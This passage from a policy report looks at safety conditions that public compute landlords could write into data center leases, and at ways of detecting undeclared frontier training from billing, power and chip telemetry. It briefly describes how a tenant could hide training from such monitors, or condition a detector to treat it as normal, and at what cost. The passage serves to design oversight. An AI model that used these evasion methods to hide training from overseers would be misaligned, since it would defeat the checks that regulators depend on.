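Landlords may also prefer to have little involvement with the data centers on their land. The Air Force is offering land on five bases to private companies, which will finance, build and run the data centers. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, officials promise to make every effort to move the base fence so that the developer's workers don't have to go through base security. A landlord that wanted to verify safety terms would then need a right to enter the site.

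### Workload-only and company-wide terms

Suppose Tern uses 200,000 chips, of which 50,000 belong to the fund and the rest are rented from private clouds. Workload-only terms bind the quarter of Tern's work done on the fund's cluster, while company-wide terms bind all of it.

Under a workload-only term requiring notice of training runs, Tern could move a run to its other 150,000 chips and pass 10^26 operations in about 19 days without telling the fund. A company-wide term would require notice wherever Tern trains. If OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted company-wide terms, a fund that supplied a quarter of the compute they use would raise its coverage from 12 to 48 percent without buying another chip.

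But Tern may have little reason to accept company-wide terms. It would be giving the fund a say over all of its work in exchange for a quarter of its compute. Another cloud provider could offer the same 50,000 chips and ask only for payment. Tern's contracts with its other suppliers may also forbid it to disclose what it does on their machines. And if several suppliers each wanted company-wide terms, Tern might have to satisfy different testing rules for the same model.

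The fund would also have trouble checking company-wide terms, because its meters and logs cover only its own cluster. For everything else, it would depend on Tern's statements, an auditor, or rival cloud companies with no obligation to help. Extending the terms to the whole company wouldn't increase the penalty either, because a fund that discovered a breach elsewhere could still withdraw only a quarter of Tern's chips. A public owner may also face legal objections when it uses a lease to control what a tenant does on other people's property.

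A lab that agreed to company-wide terms could still weaken them by signing through a subsidiary that rents computers but trains no models. To prevent this in federal funding, the AI Now Institute proposes applying subsidy caps, disclosure duties and enforcement to the ultimate parent company, counting all its subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures together. A fund that wanted company-wide safety terms would need similar wording.

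A useful middle course is to attach the duties to models. Executive Order 14141, the January 2025 order on federal sites, took this approach, calling for evaluations of models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". A clause with that wording would cover a model that Tern trained elsewhere and then served to customers from the fund's cluster. Tern could still avoid the clause for a different model by keeping it off the cluster. But that would be a real inconvenience, because labs want to run their best models wherever they have capacity. Any model the testers did examine would also be the same model that runs on other clouds.

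### What the United States has asked of tenants on federal land

Executive Order 14141 dealt mostly with matters other than AI safety. Only three of its ten lease terms bore on safety: the security standards, the agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and a term that combined military and intelligence uses of AI with regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. The subjects of the other seven included construction dates, clean power, computing capacity for small firms and American-made chips.

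The safety terms were also fairly mild. Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned to do on the site, which gave the government some advance notice, but the order set no compute threshold. The agreement with the institute only had to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The order did not require models to pass any tests, and it did not let the government delay a release. It also required only the companies that owned or operated the data center to sign that agreement. The owner, the operator and the company doing AI work there could all be different, so a lab that only rented servers from the operator might not have had to sign.

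President Trump revoked the order after six months, on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The two departments had been due to announce winning bidders by June 30. The administration objected to the old order's diversity and climate requirements, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order still offers federal land to data center developers, but it has no terms on testing models or protecting their weights. No lab is known to have signed a lease containing the old order's terms, and the revocation shows that a new government can quickly drop a public landlord's conditions.

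The agencies have kept offering land, but with different kinds of conditions. The Oak Ridge document of autumn 2025 asked for a security plan covering cyberattacks, physical intrusion and the supply chain, and it allowed security reviews throughout the lease. Its general lease requirements do not mention testing AI models. The security plan appears to have counted for little in the scoring, because the department gave the most weight to its financial return and the bidder's finances, and put the project plan, which contained the security plan, in the least important group. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for and had turned to sites in Kentucky and Ohio.

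At Paducah, the Kentucky site, the Department of Energy chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, close to the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the department promises about 8,000 construction jobs and more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs, but mentions no conditions on the AI models that will run there. Brookfield is not a frontier developer, so it would have to pass any safety terms on to its customers. The department's nuclear security agency has also chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, with 2 gigawatts of power generation on the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

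The US military asks for electricity from developers that build on its land. The Air Force requires first refusal on a developer's dedicated power supply if the grid fails. The Army has opened nine bases to data centers, and developers there must generate their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days in an outage, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Two weeks of backup power for a military base is expensive, so if developers accept that term in return for land, a public landlord can evidently ask for more than rent. The American agencies have used that bargaining power to secure energy.

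### Special Compute Zones and other proposals

*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a rebuilding.tech paper by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, sets out the clearest proposal to trade construction help for security. The zones would be regions where the federal government helps companies build computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It would speed up permits, lend money for new power plants and use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national security, to give priority to orders for transformers and turbines. In return, AI and computing companies would have to protect their technology against attacks by foreign states. The government would help by screening staff, tracking equipment shipments and employing a team to test security by trying to break in.

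Fist argues that labs underinvest in security because they are racing each other. A lab that spends enough to keep out the best Chinese hackers may fall behind one that doesn't. If every company in a zone has to meet the same standard, none of them loses ground to the others by meeting it. They could still lose ground to a lab outside the zone, so the faster construction has to be worth more to them than the security costs. A public fund would also have to offer labs something worth more than those costs. It could not change the order of a manufacturer's deliveries, but it could offer a cluster that already has power.

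Fist also thought the security requirements in Executive Order 14141 were too weak to prevent theft by foreign adversaries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), published a month before the order, likewise called for stricter security than conventional data centers have. Both proposals address the theft or sabotage of powerful systems, which is an important part of frontier safety. But Special Compute Zones would not require a lab to test whether its own model is dangerous.

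The AI Now Institute would prefer no data centers on public land. If Congress can't prohibit them, the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends requiring public research institutions to own and run them. The centers would have to use only renewable energy, respect local approval processes, make payments in place of local taxes and report every month. They could not support weapons research, fossil-fuel extraction, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, among other things. None of these conditions addresses dangerous capabilities. The conditions would also keep a commercial lab from running its own data center on the land, so they could not influence such a lab as a tenant.

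AI Now's proposed conditions on federal funding are mostly about wages, executive pay and energy, but their enforcement method would suit safety terms. A company that failed to comply would automatically have to repay part of its support, in proportion to the failure. Repeated failures would end the support and make the company ineligible for more. An automatic penalty would particularly help a fund that depended on a tenant's rent, because its managers would not have to decide each time whether to upset that tenant.

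### Research computers and commercial clouds

Public research computers have had access rules for decades, mostly to ensure that the public gets research for its money. EuroHPC, the European Union's network of shared supercomputers, is free for researchers, and companies may use it if they commit to publishing their results. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes this network and American programmes that lend computing time to universities. A duty to publish suits universities but would drive away most frontier labs, which keep their training methods secret. It could also reduce safety if the published results included methods for making a model more dangerous.

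Some rules restrict dangerous work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing policy bars users from designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its research systems, and gives them no expectation of privacy. Researchers accept these terms because the computing time is free and the machine is hard to replace. A commercial tenant with secrets to protect would object to the lack of privacy.

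California could have connected public compute with frontier safety but did not. SB 53 introduced incident reporting and also set up a group to plan CalCompute, which Nagar and Eaves describe as a proposed reserve for startups and researchers. The law's safety duties apply to large developers whether or not they use CalCompute.

Commercial cloud providers set conditions through acceptable-use policies, the rules that every customer agrees to. Amazon's policy bars illegal or fraudulent activity, attacks on computer networks, spam, the promotion of violence or terrorism, and child sexual exploitation. Amazon may disable access to anything that breaks the rules. Microsoft and Google have similar lists, and both forbid customers from mining cryptocurrency without written approval.

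These policies target abuse of the service and would not require a lab to give notice of a training run or test a model before release. A customer could train a very dangerous model without breaking them, provided the training itself was lawful and harmed nobody else on the network. The largest labs also negotiate their own contracts, which may differ from the standard policy.

These rules are still useful precedents for a public cloud. The mining rule shows that a provider can ask customers to get permission for a particular kind of lawful computing. Amazon's policy also forbids customers to let others use its services for the banned purposes, which is a simple flow-down term. A public cloud that required notice of large training runs would be extending a familiar document, although its customers would have to disclose far more information than they do under the existing rules.

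### A model clause

The following version for Tern's lease attaches most duties to models that Tern brings to the cluster. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. Tern will tell the fund who owns and directs it, and will report any change within 15 business days.
> 2. Tern will give the fund 30 days' notice before it uses the cluster to train a model whose training it expects to take more than 10^26 operations, including those run elsewhere.
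> 3. Tern will protect every model that it trains, runs or stores on the cluster to the security standard attached to this lease.
> 4. Tern will give the named testing body 30 days' access to any such model above the threshold in term 2 before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The testing body will send the fund a summary.
> 5. Tern will report any theft of such a model's weights, or any escape by the model from its technical controls, within 72 hours.
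> 6. An independent auditor will check Tern's compliance once a year.
> 7. Tern will put these duties into every sublease.
> 8. If Tern breaks a term and does not correct the breach within 14 days, the fund may limit new training jobs, then suspend training, and finally end the lease. The fund may suspend a job at once if waiting would endanger life.

Tern's lawyer would probably start with the phrase "counting work done elsewhere", which would make Tern disclose what it does on other companies' clouds and doesn't define what counts as one model. Labs often build a new model from an old one or train it on an old one's answers. The lawyer would ask for a definition that excluded both cases, while the fund would want to include at least the first.

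The lawyer would next raise confidentiality, because the fund is a public body. The Department of Energy warned bidders at Oak Ridge that their proposals were subject to the Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions, and told them to mark their trade secrets. A rival could benefit from knowing 30 days ahead that Tern would start a large run. The lawyer might agree to notify the auditor or the testing body but give the fund only a confirmation.

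The testing term has no pass mark, which a lab would like, but it can delay a product by a month. Tern would want the 30-day testing period to run alongside its own tests and to end even if the testers had not finished. It would also ask what happens if the testing body changes, since the AI Safety Institute named in Executive Order 14141 received a new name and mission within five months of the order. For similar reasons, Tern's lawyer would try to fix the security standard at the version in force on signing, while the fund would want to update it as attacks improve.

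The parties would bargain hardest over the last sentence of the clause and who decides when it applies. At Oak Ridge, a tenant could not appeal the department's decisions on foreign influence. Tern would want a neutral arbitrator to confirm a breach before any suspension, a narrow definition of danger to life, and to pay no rent while its chips were idle. Its lenders might insist on the same terms, because Tern could not repay them from a model it could not finish.

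## Checking compliance without reading the customer's work

A public fund needs some way to tell whether Tern AI is keeping to its lease. Few labs would rent from a fund that demanded to read their code, data and models, so most proposals rely on information that a provider of computing power already has or could easily collect: who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, how much data it moves, and how much electricity it draws. These records can reveal a large training run, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

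### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The paper gives providers four roles:

- A securer protects the customer's models and data with guards, locks, firewalls and barriers between tenants. These measures keep out most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not expert hackers backed by a state.
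- A record keeper stores information about who used how much computing power and when. Investigators might need it after an accident to find out who trained a model.
- A verifier compares the customer's statements with those records. If a lab said it was training several small models, the provider would look for signs of one large run.
- An enforcer limits or ends the customer's access when it breaks a rule.

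In this scheme a regulator writes the rules and inspects the providers. Under a lease, the fund would write the rules, keep the records and judge the customer, with nobody checking the fund. The auditor named in the lease would therefore need access to the fund's logs as well as Tern's.

Heim and colleagues concede that the scheme is weakest where a provider and a lab belong to the same company or have close financial ties. Both profit from fast progress, which gives them "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. These incentives are an argument for a public owner with no shares in its tenants, although its dependence on their rent would still be a conflict of interest.

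### Identity records

Suppose the fund operates the cluster as a cloud service. Tern says it will train one model on all 50,000 chips for 45 days, using about 8 × 10^25 operations. That is under the lease's threshold of 10^26, so Tern does not have to notify the fund in advance. The fund wants to know whether the estimate is right.

The provider already has an identity file on the customer from before the lease began, compiled through a know-your-customer check of who the customer is, who controls it and what it intends to do. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these checks for customers renting enough compute to train a frontier model. The provider would collect documents such as proof of incorporation and a tax number, identify every beneficial owner (a person who controls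 the company or owns at least 25 percent of it), and check the details against government registries. Later it would compare the customer's pattern of use with the stated purpose.

Banks have done this for decades, and their history suggests that reporting rules achieve little unless regulators enforce them. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Compliance cost the American financial sector an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute provider would pay much less because so few customers rent clusters of this size.

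The fund can learn who is responsible for the run from the identity file, but it needs its billing records to find out how large the run is.

### From chip-hours to operations

Cloud providers charge for chips by the hour, so the fund knows that Tern used 50,000 × 45 × 24 = 54 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues call the conversion of such figures into operations "compute accounting". In its simplest form:

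Operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. With an H100's approximate 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, Tern's run comes to

50,000 × 3,888,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

This agrees with Tern's estimate and is 22 percent below the threshold. But the fund knows for certain only the number of chips and the time. If Tern's engineers achieved 52 percent utilisation, the run would exceed the threshold. If they trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, 40 percent utilisation would give 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't record which arithmetic Tern used.

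The bill alone is more useful for ruling customers out. A customer who rented 10,000 of these chips for 45 days could not reach 10^26 operations on them, even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the fund could leave that customer alone.

The lease should fix the formula for counting operations, because small differences in the assumptions can change the result considerably. Heim and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 60,000 H100s that performs 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the chip's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, the cluster would actually perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time and reach the 10^26 threshold after 57 days.

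A cloud operator can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, because the chips have counters that record how much work they do. These counters are weaker evidence when the tenant runs the machines. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against tampering.

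Even an exact count gives only an upper limit on the size of any single job, because it covers everything that ran on the cluster. Tern might have trained one model or twenty, or spent half the time answering customers' requests.

### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a computer is running from outside signals such as power draw and network traffic. Few customers need tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for anything except training, so a cluster like that suggests training. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular patterns but have little contact with the internet, whereas a cluster that serves the public receives requests and returns answers all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that many already collect such measurements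 to improve their service.

The fund can also predict how much electricity Tern's run should use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) recorded a maximum draw of about 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s during training, 18 percent below the manufacturer's rating. Tern's chips would fill 6,250 such servers, which would draw up to 52 megawatts, not counting cooling.

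The steadiness of the load can also help distinguish training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a firm load near rated power for days or months, while demand for inference varies unpredictably. In a study cited by *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), training at its peak left about 3 percent of the rated power unused, compared with 21 percent for inference. A steady 52 megawatts for six weeks, with little outside traffic, would fit what Tern told the fund. It could also fit a climate simulation, so power use over hours or days is not enough to identify training.

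More frequent power measurements pick up the repeating steps of training. In each step, the chips process a batch of data at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. On a large cluster, this cycle repeats about once a second. Four studies in 2026 tested ways to detect training from signals like this.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second. Both studies used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training.

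Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe but needed no examples of training. The software learned what the customer's declared work looked like and flagged anything different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data center.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Main result | When the customer disguises training |
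|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with at most eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy; 3% of other work wrongly flagged as training | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, with 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
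| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center power | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute samples, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

The suitable method depends on what the fund owns. A cloud operator can use readings from the chips because it controls the machines that run the customer's software. A tenant that operates its own chips could falsify those readings, so a landlord would need its own probes or meter. The simulated meter took at least two readings a second, much more often than billing requires.

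Even with this accuracy, monitoring would produce many false alarms in daily use. Suppose a public cloud checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 were training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would correctly flag about 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 29 others, so more than a third of the flags would be mistakes. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 an hour. An operator would have to combine evidence from many chips and ask the customer for an explanation before making any accusation.

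None of the studies measured a frontier cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings also did not include reinforcement learning, which labs now use heavily. Reinforcement learning may be harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends part of that stage generating answers. With Kimpson's method, the monitor can also learn to treat training as normal if the customer secretly trains a model while the inspector records the customer's "declared" work.

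But disguising a run is expensive. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective method against the simulated facility meter needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. At the $1.34 per chip-hour used earlier for Meta, Tern's 54 million chip-hours would cost about $72 million, so even a 93 percent increase would add $67 million. Tern would save a great deal by sending the notice, unless it expected the fund to stop the run in response.

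### Encryption and proofs about a workload

A provider normally can't read what its customers compute. Customers encrypt their files in storage and in transit, and providers promise not to look at data except to maintain the service or obey the law. Confidential computing also protects data while the chip is using it. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect.

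This hides code, data and model weights from the operator, but the customer still pays for chip-hours and uses electricity. Weaker isolation can also reduce what an operator learns. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that virtualisation, which divides one physical machine among several users, obscures low-level measurements.

The same technology could help a customer prove something about its work without disclosing the rest. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, which starts only approved firmware. The chip can then sign a report identifying the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. Tern might use such a report to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. The fund would learn the result but not receive the model. *Hardware-Enabled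 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could also confirm that the readings used for workload classification came from the monitored chips.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers could not yet verify such details without seeing customers' code or data. Ansari's hardware study, published in April 2026, still classed such proofs as needing research and development. It cited a 2025 report that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, which rules out using it for frontier training, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this support. A proof also establishes only that a test ran, so somebody still has to decide whether the test was a good one.

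*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't rely on the AI chips. A device on the data center's outside connections would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The customer would keep the data. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and have the customer send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check the result without showing the auditor the contents. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

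The design requires someone to make sure that no connection bypasses the device, and a landlord that controls the building is well placed to do this. Nobody has built the device yet, though its inventors expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Rerunning AI work exactly is also difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself.

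### What a fund could use now

Ansari's hardware study rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Billing records, physical inspections and coarse power monitoring are ready now, and so is workload classification when customers cooperate. Identity checks need more work, mainly because providers have no shared system for spotting when several of them serve the same customer.

A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would give much better evidence of the number of operations, but it requires new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough data centers have the chips. A fund signing a two-year lease today could not depend on one.

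Ansari also wrote in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. The studies by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp have since produced initial figures. The next useful step would be a trial on a cluster of thousands of chips doing ordinary commercial work. A public owner is well placed to run this trial because it could test the method on its own hardware with volunteers before writing it into a lease.

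### Monitoring inference

Tern's notice clause leaves out inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap in the EU's threshold, the revoked American threshold and the British voluntary regime.

Inference can add a lot to what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it uses more computing power on each answer. One such technique enabled a model with 4 billion parameters to match OpenAI's o3-mini. A job may therefore deserve attention even if it is far too small to train a frontier model.

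Such jobs are hard to pick out. Rahman and Tajdari ran large open-weight models, including V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on machines with no more than eight chips, less than 0.02 percent of the chips in Tern's cluster. A harmful request can also look the same as a harmless one. An operator may be able to tell from power and traffic that a chip is answering questions, but not whether the questions concern cooking or a biological weapon.

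The company that serves the model to users has much better evidence. It counts the tokens (pieces of text) in each request, identifies the account that sent it, and can filter answers or suspend a user. Ansari's inference study finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms are already supported by commercial products or services from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also warns that none is adequate if the company serving the model works for a capable state that wants to deceive the inspector.

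A fund that rents out chips doesn't have this information. It could require Tern to keep request logs and act on signs of misuse, and to let the auditor check that it does both. If the fund also ran a service that offered models directly to users, it could monitor use itself, but it would hold records of what private citizens ask.

Confidential computing may be more practical for inference than for a huge training run. Ansari expects that within two or three years providers could prove that an answer came from a particular model running in a protected environment. Tern could then show that the model it serves from the cluster is the version the testers examined, which would close a gap in the testing term. The large AI companies do not yet offer such proof to customers who use their models through the standard interface.

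### Work on other companies' machines

A provider has records only of the computing it supplies to a customer, so the fund could calculate its part of a training run exactly and still not know the total.

Heim and colleagues recommend a common reporting format so that someone can add up usage across providers. They also recommend that each provider report the speed of the customer's cluster, because a cluster can be fast enough to train a frontier model even if the operations on that one site stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to share information directly, but note that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

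A lease could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring Tern to authorise each of its suppliers to send usage totals to an independent auditor. The auditor would tell the fund only whether the combined run exceeded 10^26 operations, and no supplier would see another's figures. The other suppliers would still have to agree, and their records would be no more reliable than the systems that produce them.

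### Whether the model is safe

Even perfect records would cover only a few of the lease's terms. They could support the notice requirement, expose an undeclared subtenant and help an investigator after an incident, but they could not show whether Tern's model would help someone attack a power grid. Two models trained with the same number of operations can behave very differently, and the difference may depend on data or safety training that electricity records would not reveal.

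The testing term therefore needs people or software with access to the model itself. The testers could send it questions and tasks through a private connection while the weights stay on Tern's part of the cluster.

A single round of tests before release would also miss some risks. Goemans and colleagues stress that a model can gain abilities after testing when someone gives it more inference compute, better tools or confidential data. For instance, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, became the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Tern's lease could give the testers access again after a major change to the tools around the model.

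### The privacy objection

Labs have good reasons to dislike even this limited monitoring. A rival would be as interested in records of chip use as in advance notice of a run, and Tern's customers would not want a public body to learn what they ask its models.

Egan and Heim reply that the provider already knows the chip-hours and the layout of the cluster because it needs them to fill the order and bill the customer. It would not have to read any code or data. Heim and colleagues add that frontier thresholds affect only a few companies, whose usage records have less protection under privacy law than personal data. They also suggest that a provider could keep the details to itself and tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

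This answer works well for billing records but less well for detailed electrical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of a model's calculations. A probe that an inspector installs only to detect training might therefore also collect some of the customer's secrets.

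The fund can reduce this risk by taking fewer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, though they did not test whether the reduced recordings were safe from such attacks. A meter for the whole building that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less about any one chip. The fund could also process the readings on site and keep only the result, such as "consistent with declared work".

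Government access is harder to deal with by contract. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A public fund might find such an order even harder to resist than a private company would. Confidential computing offers some protection, since an operator can't hand over data it has no way to read. The lease could also set a date for deleting the usage records the operator does hold, late enough to allow for the yearly audit and any investigation already under way.

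## When a lab would accept the terms rather than leave

A lab may rent from another provider if disclosure, monitoring and testing are more of a burden than moving. The fund would also lose rent if the lab left over the safety terms.

### A simple model of the lab's choice

Let C be the cost to the lab of complying with the terms, and L the cost of leaving. The lab stays if C is less than L, where

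L = pRT + gR(v − 1) + M

- R is the rent the lab pays the fund each month.
- p is the premium, the fraction by which replacement compute costs more than the fund's.
- T is the number of months over which the lab compares the two options.
- g is the gap, in months, between losing the fund's cluster and having a replacement running.
- v is the revenue the lab earns for each dollar of rent.
- M is the one-time cost of moving software and data.

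The first part, pRT, is the extra rent. The second is the profit the lab loses while it waits. Each month it loses vR in revenue but stops paying R, so its profit falls by vR − R.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, the rocket company that owns SpaceXAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a lab pays a public fund the same rent and takes in $2 of revenue for each dollar of it. If leaving the fund means six months without computing, the lab loses 6 × $1.25 billion × (2 − 1) = $7.5 billion. If the replacement costs 10 percent more, the lab also pays an extra $1.5 billion a year. With no gap and a replacement that costs 2 percent more, leaving costs only $0.3 billion a year.

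The table compares several cases over twelve months of renting the replacement, leaving out the cost of migration.

| Case | Monthly rent | Gap | Premium | Profit lost | Extra rent | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of spare compute | $1.25bn | None | 2% | $0 | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Dearer compute, no wait | $1.25bn | None | 10% | $0 | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Severe shortage | $1.25bn | 6 months | 10% | $7.5bn | $1.5bn | $9.0bn |
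| Severe shortage, smaller fund | $0.25bn | 6 months | 10% | $1.5bn | $0.3bn | $1.8bn |

Now suppose compliance costs the lab $1 billion a year, mostly because the testing term delays two new models by a month each. The lab would leave in the first case and stay in the other three. Even in the first case, it would stay if it had to wait at least 17 days for the replacement. Each month of waiting costs this lab as much as paying an 8 percent premium for a year.

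The scarcity of compute therefore matters more than the fund's size. The fund in the last row supplies a fifth as much compute as the one in the first, but leaving it costs the lab six times as much. A fund could own a large share of the world's chips and still have almost no influence if other owners had idle chips available at the same price.

Cluster size still matters somewhat, because a lab can replace a small cluster faster than a large one and some compliance costs do not shrink with the rent. At the $1.34 per chip-hour used earlier for Meta, Tern AI would pay about $49 million a month for its 50,000 chips. Even with a six-month gap and a 10 percent premium, leaving would cost Tern only about $350 million. If the terms applied to the whole company and cost it $1 billion a year in delayed products, it would leave. A small public landlord should therefore ask for terms that affect only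 the work or models on its own cluster.

### The profit at stake

The assumed $2 of revenue per dollar of rent is close to Anthropic's own figure. When it filed to go public, Anthropic reported more than $2 of revenue per dollar of computing infrastructure, according to Kahn. But Cape Fear Advisors calculate from the amended filing that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second. That is about $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, which would reduce the cost of the six-month gap from $7.5 billion to $5.4 billion.

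Falling prices for AI services could further reduce the profit a lab loses while it waits for replacement capacity. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 while chip rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a lab earned only $1.20 per dollar of rent, a six-month gap would cost it $1.5 billion. So a chip shortage makes replacement capacity more expensive but does not guarantee that a lab loses much profit while it waits.

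An average like this also shows little about which work would stop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.28 billion of revenue, according to Kahn. A lab that lost one cluster would probably move its customers to its remaining machines and cut research first. Its revenue might barely fall at first, and the main damage would come later if its next model was late. That loss is harder to estimate and could be larger than the one in the formula.

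### Rental prices in 2026

Rents for AI chips rose through most of 2026. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30 percent by May. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

An hour on Nvidia's B200 chip cost $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months before, according to the price-index company Ornn. The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports both sets of figures. A lab that signed at Ornn's earlier price and had to find a replacement in December would have paid 40 percent more. For the lab in the example, that would add $6 billion a year, four times the extra rent at a 10 percent premium.

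But the market had also begun to cool. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) relays reports that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its biggest customers already paid. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate.

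JPMorgan estimated in June that chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may also free some capacity. Сизов reports that the index companies Ornn and Silicon Data dispute talk of a glut, as Ornn saw a single dip after the rules took effect and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand.

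Rents in December were still well above late-summer levels, so a fund with an empty cluster would have been in a strong position to ask for safety terms. A fund that starts building now cannot count on that when it opens. If supply has caught up by then, the fund may have to lower its rent to fill the building even if it asks for no safety terms.

### How long a replacement takes

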